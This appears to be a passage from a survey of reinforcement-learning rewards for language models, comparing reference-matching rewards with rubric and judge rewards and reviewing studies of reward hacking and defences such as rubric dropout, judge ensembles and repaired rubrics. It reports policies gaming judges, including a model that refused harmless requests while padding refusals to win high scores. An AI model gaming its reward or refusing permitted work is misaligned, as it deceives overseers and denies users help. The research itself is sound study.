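Most words in a reference answer have little to do with whether it is right. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore base the reward on only selected parts of the reference. In their method, RLVRR, a language model reads the prompt and lists the points an answer must cover. For each point, it then extracts keywords of one or two words from the reference. These keywords make up about 15% of the reference.

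During training, a program finds these keywords in the rollout, keeping their order and any repeats, and compares the resulting list with the list from the reference. The content reward is

$$r_c=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{LCS}(K_z^m,K_y^m)}{\max(|K_z^m|,|K_y^m|)}$$

where $M$ is the number of points, $K_z^m$ and $K_y^m$ are the keyword lists for point $m$ in the reference and the rollout, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence that both lists contain in the same order. If the reference has "Facebook", "Meta Platforms", "October 2021" and the rollout has only the first two, the score for that point is 2/3. If the rollout repeats "Facebook" four times before "Meta Platforms", its list has five entries and the score falls to 2/5. With several references, the program uses the best match for each point.

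The other half of the reward covers style. The language model writes three to six short Python functions and gives each a weight. These functions test whether an answer resembles the reference in length, number of paragraphs, use of headings and similar features. The style reward is the total weight of the tests that the answer passes. RLVRR averages the two halves, and no language model scores answers during training. A training step with RLVRR took 0.7% longer than one with a random reward, compared with 8.3% longer for a preference model.

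Jiang and colleagues started from 100,000 prompts and had GPT-4o-mini write all the reference answers. They randomly sampled 10,000 prompts for GRPO and trained the same models with five other rewards. Four are relevant here: BLEU, a strong preference model, a rubric with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and RLPR, which rewards the average probability of the reference's tokens. The table gives averages over five benchmarks of open-ended requests and instruction following, each from three training runs.

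| Training | Qwen2.5-3B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| SFT, same 10,000 prompts | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Reference likelihood (RLPR) | 27.5 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| Rubric judge | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
| Preference model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| SFT, 100,000 prompts | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

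Plain likelihood scored 0.2 to 1.3 points below both judges on all three models. These gaps are small. One of the benchmarks, Arena-Hard, measures the win rate over 500 prompts, which has a standard error of about 2.2 points when the rate is near 50%. Repeating the training doesn't remove this error, because every run answers the same prompts. It is safer to conclude that likelihood, the rubric judge and the preference model did about equally well, and that none of them did much better than SFT on the same prompts. This may also be a hard test of RLPR. Jiang and colleagues note that earlier experiments with it used answers of about ten words, whereas the additional references they generated averaged about 650 tokens.

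RLVRR's lead over the preference model is larger, at 2.0 to 2.5 points. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, about four fifths of that lead comes from IFEval and FollowBench, two benchmarks that test whether an answer obeys stated constraints such as a word limit. On the two benchmarks that compare whole answers, RLVRR was ahead by only 0.8 and 1.4 points. RLVRR trains on length and formatting checks, so it might be expected to do well on constraints. The pattern doesn't hold for the Llama model, which its developer had already instruction-tuned. There the largest gain, 4.2 points, was on AlpacaEval 2, which compares whole answers and corrects for length.

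The smaller Qwen model's average depended heavily on the details of the reward. Without the style checks, it fell from 31.1 to 28.3, level with the rubric judge. When the program counted which keywords appeared but ignored their order and repetition, the average fell to 17.8, because the policy learned to write extremely long answers that mentioned everything. Replacing the keywords with randomly chosen words gave 27.0. When Llama 3 70B wrote the references and the checks instead of GPT-4o-mini, the average was 28.9, practically the same as for the preference model, which uses no references. So the result supports one carefully designed reward with good references more than it supports matching a reference in general.

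### Why BLEU did worse in the second study

Both Chang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, so the starting model can't explain why BLEU finished 1.3 points behind a reward model in Chang and colleagues' experiment and 5.7 points behind in Jiang and colleagues'. The experiments used different sets of benchmarks, but both sets include Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1-mini as judge, and the gap also differed there. BLEU scored 29.3 against the reward model's 29.8 in Chang and colleagues' experiment, and 44.1 against 53.5 in Jiang and colleagues'.

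The choice of prompts probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies. Chang and colleagues selected prompts on which the starting model's outputs barely overlapped with the references, while Jiang and colleagues used random prompts. When Chang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model with BLEU on sets of 1,000 prompts, it averaged 45.3 after training on the hardest prompts, 40.7 on random ones and 33.4 on the easiest, which is slightly worse than no training. The 4.6-point difference between the hardest and random prompts is similar in size to the disagreement between the studies, although the studies' averages cover different benchmarks.

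Hard prompts may suit BLEU because an untuned model often fails them completely. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the model answered a request for headlines about renewable energy with a programming exercise and some Korean text. Word overlap can easily separate such a reply from a real answer. It is much less useful for ranking eight sensible answers, where most differences in wording don't matter. The choice of prompts mattered less for the reward model. When Chang and colleagues trained with it on the prompts where it scored the starting model lowest, the result was almost the same as with the prompts BLEU had selected.

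Length is another likely cause. BLEU agreed less with human judgments when the reference was much longer or shorter than the answers, because unmatched words outweighed the few informative matches. Chang and colleagues excluded references of more than 512 tokens from their main dataset. In a separate run, they used references from Gemini 2.5 Pro that averaged 670 tokens, while the policy could write at most 512. The trained model scored 34.6, about the same as with no training. The references that Jiang and colleagues generated were nearly as long, but their policy could write up to 1,024 tokens.

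The Llama results differ because the two studies started from different models. Chang and colleagues started from a weak version they had briefly fine-tuned themselves, and training with BLEU improved it. Jiang and colleagues started from the finished Instruct model, and BLEU made it worse, with IFEval falling from 76.8 to 69.2. A model that already answers well has little to learn from another model's phrasing. Jiang and colleagues also used a newer preference model, which may have widened the gap. Neither study trained with BLEU on the hardest of Jiang and colleagues' 10,000 prompts, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from prompt selection.

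### Ranking rollouts by the likelihood of a reference

*OPERA* tests a likelihood reward on creative writing. It scores each of 16 rollouts to a prompt by how probable the reference answer is after the rollout's reasoning and response. The first part of the reward is the share of the other 15 rollouts with a lower score. A rollout that scores higher than 12 of them gets 0.8, regardless of the size of the differences.

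The second part counts useful reflection. The method divides the reasoning into steps and looks for steps that contain a phrase such as "wait", "but" or "let me think". Such a step counts if the reference is more probable after it than before it. With $n$ as the number of these steps and $R_{\text{rank}}$ as the first part, the reward is

$$R=0.3\,R_{\text{rank}}+0.7\tanh(n/2)$$

The tanh function levels off, so one useful step gives 0.46, three give 0.91, and further steps add little. The weights strongly favour reflection: a rollout that ranks last in its group but has three useful reflections earns 0.63, while one that ranks first but contains no reflection earns 0.30. The count also ignores steps that make the reference less likely, so a policy could in principle make a mistake, write "wait", correct it and be rewarded for the correction.

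Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 20,000 reasoning traces from a larger Qwen model. The reinforcement learning used 1,165 writing prompts and 509 mathematics problems, and lasted only 26 training steps. A language model helped choose the writing prompts by picking those on which the policy's answers scored 2 or 3 out of 5 against the reference. For comparison, the researchers trained the same fine-tuned model with a rubric reward. The table shows this comparison along with their tests of separate parts of the method.

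| Training | WritingBench | Creative Writing V3 | HelloBench, guided writing | HelloBench, text completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.08 | 65.25 | 37.12 | 35.77 |
| SFT | 76.63 | 71.92 | 41.96 | 38.70 |
| SFT, then rubric reward | 76.40 | 71.47 | 45.06 | 32.52 |
| SFT, then full OPERA reward | 78.19 | 72.89 | 49.79 | 38.91 |
| SFT, then likelihood ranking only | 77.15 | 71.29 | 41.63 | 38.92 |
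| SFT, then reflection count only | 77.01 | 68.56 | 46.60 | 33.69 |
| SFT, then mathematics problems only | 77.91 | 69.69 | 42.47 | 36.04 |

The full reward beat the rubric on all four tests. On Creative Writing V3, however, SFT had already raised the score by 6.67 points, and OPERA's reward added another 0.97. On text completion, the reward added 0.21. The HelloBench leads of 4.73 and 6.39 points look large partly because the researchers stretched that scale by a factor of four. On the original 100-point scale, they are about 1.2 and 1.6 points. They are also smaller than the standard deviations reported for OPERA's scores, 9.67 and 6.58. The 1.79-point lead on WritingBench looks more reliable because it is about three times the standard deviation there.

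Even that lead is hard to attribute to the reference answers. Training on mathematics alone, with a reward only for correct results, gave a WritingBench score of 77.91. The rubric run ended below this and slightly below SFT, so much of the gap may come from a rubric that hindered training. Every piece of writing was graded on the same criteria (constraints, structure, vocabulary and use of the background information), whereas Gunjal and colleagues had given each prompt its own. The rubric judge also received the reference answer, so the experiment compares two ways of using a reference and doesn't show whether having one helps.

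The likelihood ranking alone is the closest in the table to an ordinary reconstruction reward. It did no better than SFT on two tests, matched it on a third and gained half a point on WritingBench. It scored higher than the rubric reward on two tests and lower on two. In the RLPR results, likelihood also scored close to SFT and the judges. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had found a similar tie with SFT when they measured perplexity on long answers. OPERA's better results also needed the reflection-count bonus, which by itself did poorly on Creative Writing V3.

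The researchers also replaced perplexity with a judge when building the SFT data, and scores dropped by 6.13 points on Creative Writing V3 and 4.51 on WritingBench. Both drops are larger than any difference between the two rewards on those tests. But at that stage, the perplexity method chose the reasoning step the model itself found most predictable, without using a reference answer. The result is therefore evidence about using the model's confidence to filter training data, not about reconstructing withheld text.

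### Tests with known answers

On tasks with a checkable answer, researchers can compare the two kinds of reward without relying on a judge to evaluate the results. In *SoftmaxGRPO*, Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematical tasks with several rewards. One was the likelihood of an expert answer under the model. Another came from a learned critic, following RARO, a method that Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) introduced in *Escaping the Verifier*.

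RARO's critic is given an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, and must identify the expert's or declare a tie. The policy receives a reward when the critic picks the policy's answer, and a smaller reward for a tie. The critic is rewarded for choosing correctly, so it keeps learning as the policy improves. The critic and the policy share one set of parameters. The critic is a judge, but it learns its standards entirely from the expert answers.

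On DeepMath, a set of varied mathematics problems, accuracy was 30.0% before training, 37.7% with the likelihood reward, 41.3% with the critic and 50.9% with a program that checked the answers. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to reach a target, the likelihood reward reached 2.2%, barely above the 2.0% before training, while the critic reached 54.4% and the checker 57.7%. The expert answers contained enough information to learn from, since a simple text-similarity reward based on them reached 45.1%. These results clearly favour the learned critic over the likelihood reward, and the gaps are much larger than those in the writing experiments. They may not carry over to writing, where a critic can identify expert text by its style rather than its quality.

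Both groups also trained on poems. Cai and colleagues report that, with GPT-5 as judge, poems from their 7-billion-parameter policy beat the expert's poem 19.1 percentage points more often than those of the best baseline. Hernandez and colleagues combined a text-similarity reward based on expert poems with a modified version of GRPO, and raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 35.0% to 68.0%, also as judged by a language model. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports on a simpler mixture, in which an ordinary judge sees a reference answer. Training with these judges worked better than SFT on the references or training with judges that saw no reference, and about as well as training with ArmoRM, a strong preference model.

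### The limits of scores from language models

Nearly all the open-ended results above are scores from language models. This could favour a policy trained under a judge if the judge that later scores it has similar biases. It could also favour RLVRR, because GPT-4o-mini wrote its references, keywords and style checks, and GPT-4.1-mini, from the same company, scored or helped to score four of the five benchmarks. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges score answers from related models higher, and that they give higher marks than people do to text they can easily predict. The fifth benchmark, IFEval, uses a program to check the constraints. RLVRR beat the preference model there by 4.6 points on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, so judge bias can't explain all of its advantage.

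*OPERA* used judges from three companies, so bias towards one family of models is less of a concern. It also compared the likelihood ranking of eight answers to each of 50 writing prompts with GPT-4o's scores, and found a rank correlation of 0.58. The paper describes GPT-4o as a stand-in for human reasoning, but the correlation measures agreement between a likelihood and a judge, and both could be wrong in the same way.

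Such scores are least reliable for creative writing. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a judge's ratings of human-written stories with people's ratings on 11 subjective qualities. Only one of the rank correlations was above 0.30, and the correlation for surprise was 0.01. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reports a more basic failure in judges asked which of two stories was more creative. Every post-trained judge failed a simple competence check that the untuned models passed, and some chose by position when the text was scrambled. Post-training barely increased the judges' preference for predictable stories, so their trouble with creativity seems to have another cause.

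*StoryAlign* (2026) reports that reward models often prefer stories by language models to stories by people. In an experiment that uses real novels as the withheld text, a judge might therefore lower the policy's score if the reward succeeded in making it write more like a novelist. A policy that learned to imitate GPT-4o-mini would not be penalized this way. Comparisons scored by language models could thus be biased toward model-written references over human-written ones.

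However, the bias doesn't always favour the reference's style. In *BenGER*, the benchmark of German legal reasoning, the language-model judge gave less credit to solutions that overlapped heavily with the reference than human graders did, who didn't know who had written each solution. BLEU had a correlation of 0.70 with the human grades. There were only 45 solutions, and the human graders used a rubric based on the same reference, so some correlation was to be expected. Still, a judge with this tendency would understate what a reward like BLEU achieves on legal questions.

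The policies in the direct comparisons were also small, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and several began as base models that could hardly follow instructions. Training toward almost any sensible target improves such a model, and GPT-4o-mini's answers are good enough to imitate. A developer training a leading model has no stronger model to supply the references, and would need expert answers or existing human-written texts.

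Chang and colleagues' 120 pairs, rated by two co-authors, appear to be the only published human comparison between a policy trained to match references and one trained by a judge. No published experiment seems to have trained a policy on only human-written references and then asked independent readers to compare its outputs with those of a judge-trained policy. In the closest test, Chang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model with BLEU on the same 1,000 hard prompts, using references from different sources. The dataset's own references gave the best result, 45.3, while the best set from a single language model, o4-mini, gave 42.9. People wrote 45.2% of the references in the full collection of 50,000, which may have helped. But the researchers had chosen the hard prompts by their BLEU scores against those same references, and they did not test the human-written ones separately.

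## How trained models exploit judges, and the defences

A judge-based reward can fail in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric leaves out something important. Suppose a criterion requires a medical answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A response that says only that blood volume changes doesn't meet this criterion, but a careless judge might credit it because the topic matches. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second failure with a response that correctly names Paris as the capital of France and then places it in Asia. If the rubric checks only the name of the capital, even a perfect judge gives this response full marks.

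Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2022 that when a policy trains against a learned reward model, its score from that model keeps rising, but its score from a gold judge (a stronger evaluator that plays no part in training) rises and then falls. They called this over-optimisation, and later experiments have found the same pattern with rubrics.

### One training judge and a panel of three

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They trained once with GPT-4o mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open-weight model. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same criteria during training but supplied no reward. On the untrained policy's responses, GPT-4o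 mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both domains.

Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the policy's new credit was undeserved:

$$E(t)=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N$ is 1 if the training judge credits a criterion that it did not credit at the previous checkpoint, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the policy gains credit for criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 3, the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%.

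With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward kept rising, but the panel's medical score rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the policy ended at 0.316 on HealthBench. Its exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the medical exploitation rate also rose by about 25 percentage points for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

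The four runs produced 53,447 undeserved credits. In 36.0% of them, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some. In 34.6%, the judge treated something as stated that the response had only implied or had left out. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim, as in the pregnancy example. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions barely changed over training, so the policies seem to have exploited the same kinds of error more often rather than finding new ones.

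The panel is an imperfect reference. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with about 3,200 expert labels in each domain, using macro-F1, which combines how well a judge identifies passes and failures. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B about 80, and GPT-4o mini 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B was about as close to the experts as the panel members were, so some of its apparent errors may be disagreements between equally good judges. That explanation is less plausible for GPT-4o mini, whose exploitation rate climbed during training.

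Calling three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers also tested a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, sampled ten responses for each of 300 prompts, and calculated

$$\Delta=\text{mean}\big[\ell(o\mid x)-\ell(o\mid x,C)\big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $C$ the rubric, $o$ a response and $\ell$ the average log-likelihood per token under the policy. $\Delta$ is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without the rubric, the kind of answer it would write with it. Within each run, $\Delta$ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and it peaked within 100 steps of that score. The training reward always peaked at or near the end, so it never indicated when to stop.

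### The checkpoint that won on the rubric

The medical run with GPT-OSS-120B looks successful on these measures. With the rubric, the panel preferred the final checkpoint to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings on a 1-to-7 scale were as follows.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
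| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this reversal. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Training increased the share of presence criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more presence criteria also tended to make more incorrect claims, mainly because their longer answers contained more claims. The proportion of claims that were incorrect was about the same.

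The comparison without a rubric may have been somewhat biased against long answers, because the judges were told to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but no people compared the responses. A stronger training judge reduced the damage. The overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with GPT-4o mini as the training judge, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B.

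### Planting a known bias

These experiments can't show which of a judge's habits the policy exploited, because an ordinary judge has many. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a judge's score as a sum:

$$J=r_{\text{true}}+B+\epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real quality, $B$ the effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ random noise. In this model, reward hacking means that the average of $B$ is rising while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ is flat or falling. Noise can slow learning, but it doesn't consistently favour one kind of answer as a bias does.

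Nobody can observe $r_{\text{true}}$ directly, so Wang, Hao and colleagues used an ordinary rubric judge's score in its place and added a bias to the reward. A response earned an extra 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, which was a particular kind of word, a fixed format, a blessing or explicit self-praise. A response with the feature and an ordinary score of 0.4 would therefore earn 0.9, more than a response without it that scored 0.8. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on instruction following and on medical questions, with one planted bias in each run. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

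Hacking began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. The researchers compared the starting step with an odds ratio measuring how strongly the feature was associated with successful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means that the feature and success are unrelated. On instruction following, the favoured words had a ratio of 1.09 and hacking began at step 116. The fixed format had a ratio of 0.86 and hacking began at step 301, while self-praise had a ratio of 0.53 and hacking began at step 478. A feature that often accompanies good answers gets extra reinforcement from the ordinary score, so the policy may find the bonus sooner. Six runs are few for testing this relationship.

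The self-praise run on medical questions scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the planted bias. In the instruction-following run, self-praise also lowered the score on a strict test, from 31.7 before training to 23.7. But this decline did not show up on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers. The same model scored 10.5 there, compared with 10.3 before training and 8.5 after training without the bias.

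### Predicting the first weakness

A judge may have a serious flaw that the policy never finds because it never writes answers that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which flaw the policy would exploit first by multiplying how often the policy produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it, a product they call exposure. With 256 responses per training step, a pattern that occurs in 2% of responses and is accepted 61% of the time earns about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that is accepted 90% of the time but occurs in only 0.5% of responses earns about 1.2, so the policy should exploit the more common pattern first.

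They tested this on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which let a hidden program check the policy's work. The patterns were 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as bare claims of correctness and stray symbols. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy wrote them on its own only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers added examples to its fine-tuning data. They then trained it with GRPO in 36 main runs against seven judges. The policy exploited a judge in 12 runs, and the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in six of those 12 runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in two. In six further runs with only two patterns, making up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data, exposure again predicted the first exploited pattern every time.

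Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight responses, GRPO gives each accepted response an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, judges accepted about 20% of responses to the hard problems, which gave each accepted response an advantage of about 1.9. They accepted about 64% of responses to the easy problems, for an advantage of about 0.7. A worthless answer that a judge accepts therefore has a much stronger effect on training when the policy rarely produces good answers.

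A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not protect it from exploitation. In a comparison of two related judges, the policy exploited the 97.9%-accurate judge in all three hard runs and the 93.3%-accurate judge in only one. Exposure predicts only the start of exploitation, since a pattern the judge accepts more often can take over later. The experiment doesn't show how often such patterns would arise without the seeding.

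### Judges that reason

If judges make careless mistakes, having them reason before scoring might help. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen judges on its scores, training some to score directly and others to reason first by imitating the gold judge's reasoning. They then used each judge to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

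Every policy trained with a direct-scoring judge ended up hacking the reward. Larger judges only delayed this, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by the gold judge raised its agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the policies still hacked the reward. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed less with the gold judge, at 85.9, yet the gold judge's scores for its policies kept rising. Agreement on a fixed set of responses therefore poorly predicted what would happen in training. Copying the gold judge's reasoning also mattered, because policies trained with reasoning judges that had not copied it hacked the reward too.

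The apparent success was another kind of reward hacking. The researchers read about 100 responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and found that it consistently refused harmless requests and added text that made the refusals look correct and well done. The gold judge gave these useless answers high scores, and rewriting the judge's instructions to target the pattern did not fix the problem. The policy also won about 90% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4.1, and scored above Gemini 2.5. A second policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3 model.

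The smaller judges may have copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to fool a smaller judge also fooled the gold judge. Its success with GPT-4.1 shows that the weakness wasn't confined to one family of training judges, although the two Qwen policies did less well on Arena-Hard. A rising gold score therefore doesn't prove that a policy has improved. Here, reading a sample of the outputs would have exposed the failure immediately.

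### Rubric dropout

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, randomly remove some of the criteria each time they compute a reward:

$$R_S=\frac{\sum_{j\in S}w_j\,c_j}{\sum_{j\in S}w_j}$$

Here $S$ is the set of criteria kept in the rubric for that step, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is the judge's mark for it, 1 or 0. All the rollouts for a prompt share the same selection, so their rewards remain comparable. The judge still marks the full list in one call, so the method adds no calls.

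If each criterion is dropped independently with probability $f$, dropout changes a response's expected lead over its group, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, only by a factor of $1-f$. The variance of the lead is

$$f(1-f)\sum_j w_j^2\delta_j^2$$

where $\delta_j$ is the difference between the response's mark on criterion $j$ and the group's average. Suppose two responses are both 2 points ahead, one because of a single heavily weighted criterion and the other because of four criteria worth 0.5 points each. With half the criteria dropped, the variance is 1 for the first response and 0.25 for the second. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this extra noise slows learning from tricks that satisfy one criterion, but they treat it as an intuition rather than a proven cause.

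The experiments used GPT-4o mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score on difficult medical prompts peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The share of criteria that the training judge wrongly credited fell from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science.

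Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. The science policy still lost 16.4 points from its peak with dropout. Peak scores were nearly the same with and without dropout, and stopping the science run without dropout at its peak would have given 67.5%, ten points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training. Removing 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than removing none, and a 1.7-billion-parameter policy gained nothing in medicine from removing 50%.

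If a rubric contains the same requirement twice, removing half the criteria independently leaves at least one copy active about 75% of the time. Block dropout groups similar criteria and removes them together, so the requirement is active only 50% of the time. Block dropout improved the gold score further in both domains and at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria on which rollouts differed most instead lowered the medical score to 27.0%.

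### Judge ensembles

Averaging several judges might cancel out their individual mistakes, but a plain average can do worse than the better judge alone. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy separately with each of five judges and obtained HealthBench scores between 0.296 and 0.339. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave 0.338, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone gave 0.296, and a plain average of the two gave 0.307. The score rose to 0.347 when the researchers ignored rollouts on which the two judges strongly disagreed, by giving those rollouts the group's average reward so that their advantage was zero.

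The best version also gives more weight to confident judges. A judge's confidence is

$$c=\frac{1}{1+\text{Var}}$$

where Var is the variance of the probabilities it gives to the ratings from 1 to 5. If one judge is certain of a 4 and another is evenly split between 2 and 4, their confidences are 1 and 0.5. The weighted rating is (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5, or 3.67, compared with a plain average of 3.5. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini as the judges, this method scored 0.330 alone and 0.364 when it also ignored strong disagreements.

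The results were sensitive to the disagreement threshold. On a 1,000-prompt subset, ignoring differences above 30% of the rating scale gave a score of 0.330. A 35% threshold gave 0.273, and a 15% threshold gave 0.251, which was below the untrained model's 0.266. The researchers chose the 30% threshold on that subset, which came from the same benchmark as the final test, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated. GPT-4o mini also served as both training judge and evaluator, although an unrelated judge also ranked the combined method first. On the GPQA-Diamond science test, the ensemble scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference was not statistically significant.

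An ensemble can't correct a bias that all its judges share, because they won't disagree about it. Ignoring cases where the judges disagree can also exclude those in which only one judge detected a dangerous mistake.

### Repairing rubrics before training

*Rubric Armor* looks for missing criteria before training starts. One model writes a response that passes the current rubric but has a serious defect. If another model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric so that the response loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the change preserves the other valid criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. In the Paris example, a repaired rubric would also check the city's location.

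Averaged over nine sets of paired responses, the repaired rubrics scored the better response higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the best competing method. An otherwise similar process that did not deliberately write bad responses reached only 72.8%. In later reinforcement learning, Yang, Zhang and colleagues report that the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings.

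This approach can repair only defects that the attacking model finds and the checking model recognises. The rubric then stays fixed, so the policy may later find a different weakness. The training judge may also still misapply the improved rubric.

### Protocol-level rubrics

A rubric can contain every important criterion and still reward a bad answer, because a weighted sum lets easy points make up for a critical omission. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a policy that answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for the case. One criterion required the answer not to bury the referral to a doctor in a long text.

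Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on such sums raised its rubric coverage on HealthBench from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness score, based on physician-written criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Before training, the researchers had tested the incentive by editing the model's answers. Naming an extra relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

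Protocol-level rubrics divide the criteria into two to five groups that correspond to stages of the task:

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is a group of criteria, $q_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\tilde w_k$ is the group's total weight. Because the $q_i$ are multiplied, a group earns credit only if the response meets every criterion in it. Suppose three criteria have equal weight: telling the parent to see a doctor, explaining how urgent this is, and recommending fluids. A response that leaves out only the doctor earns 2/3 under a sum, but 1/3 if the doctor and the urgency form one group. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit.

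This method raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage from 32.1 to 35.0. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them raised appropriateness to 34.9, so most of the improvement in appropriateness came from changing how the marks combine. Training that made additive answers 42% shorter left appropriateness at 27.1, so length alone does not explain the difference. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most learning.

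The grouped rubric recovered less than 40% of the loss, and the policy still scored well below the untrained model. The group scores are still added together, so the policy can gain reward by writing more material for another group. A simpler method had the judge read the whole list and give one overall score. It did about as well in medicine, with 36.7 for appropriateness and 34.9 for coverage. SFT on released example answers reached 66.3 for appropriateness but lowered accuracy on separate medical and science exams.

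Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this kind of reversal mainly to missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum. The partial recovery suggests that both contribute. The problem also depends on the task. On writing prompts, the same additive reward raised appropriateness by 16 points, and two judges without a rubric preferred the trained policy in nearly every comparison. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

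### Debate training

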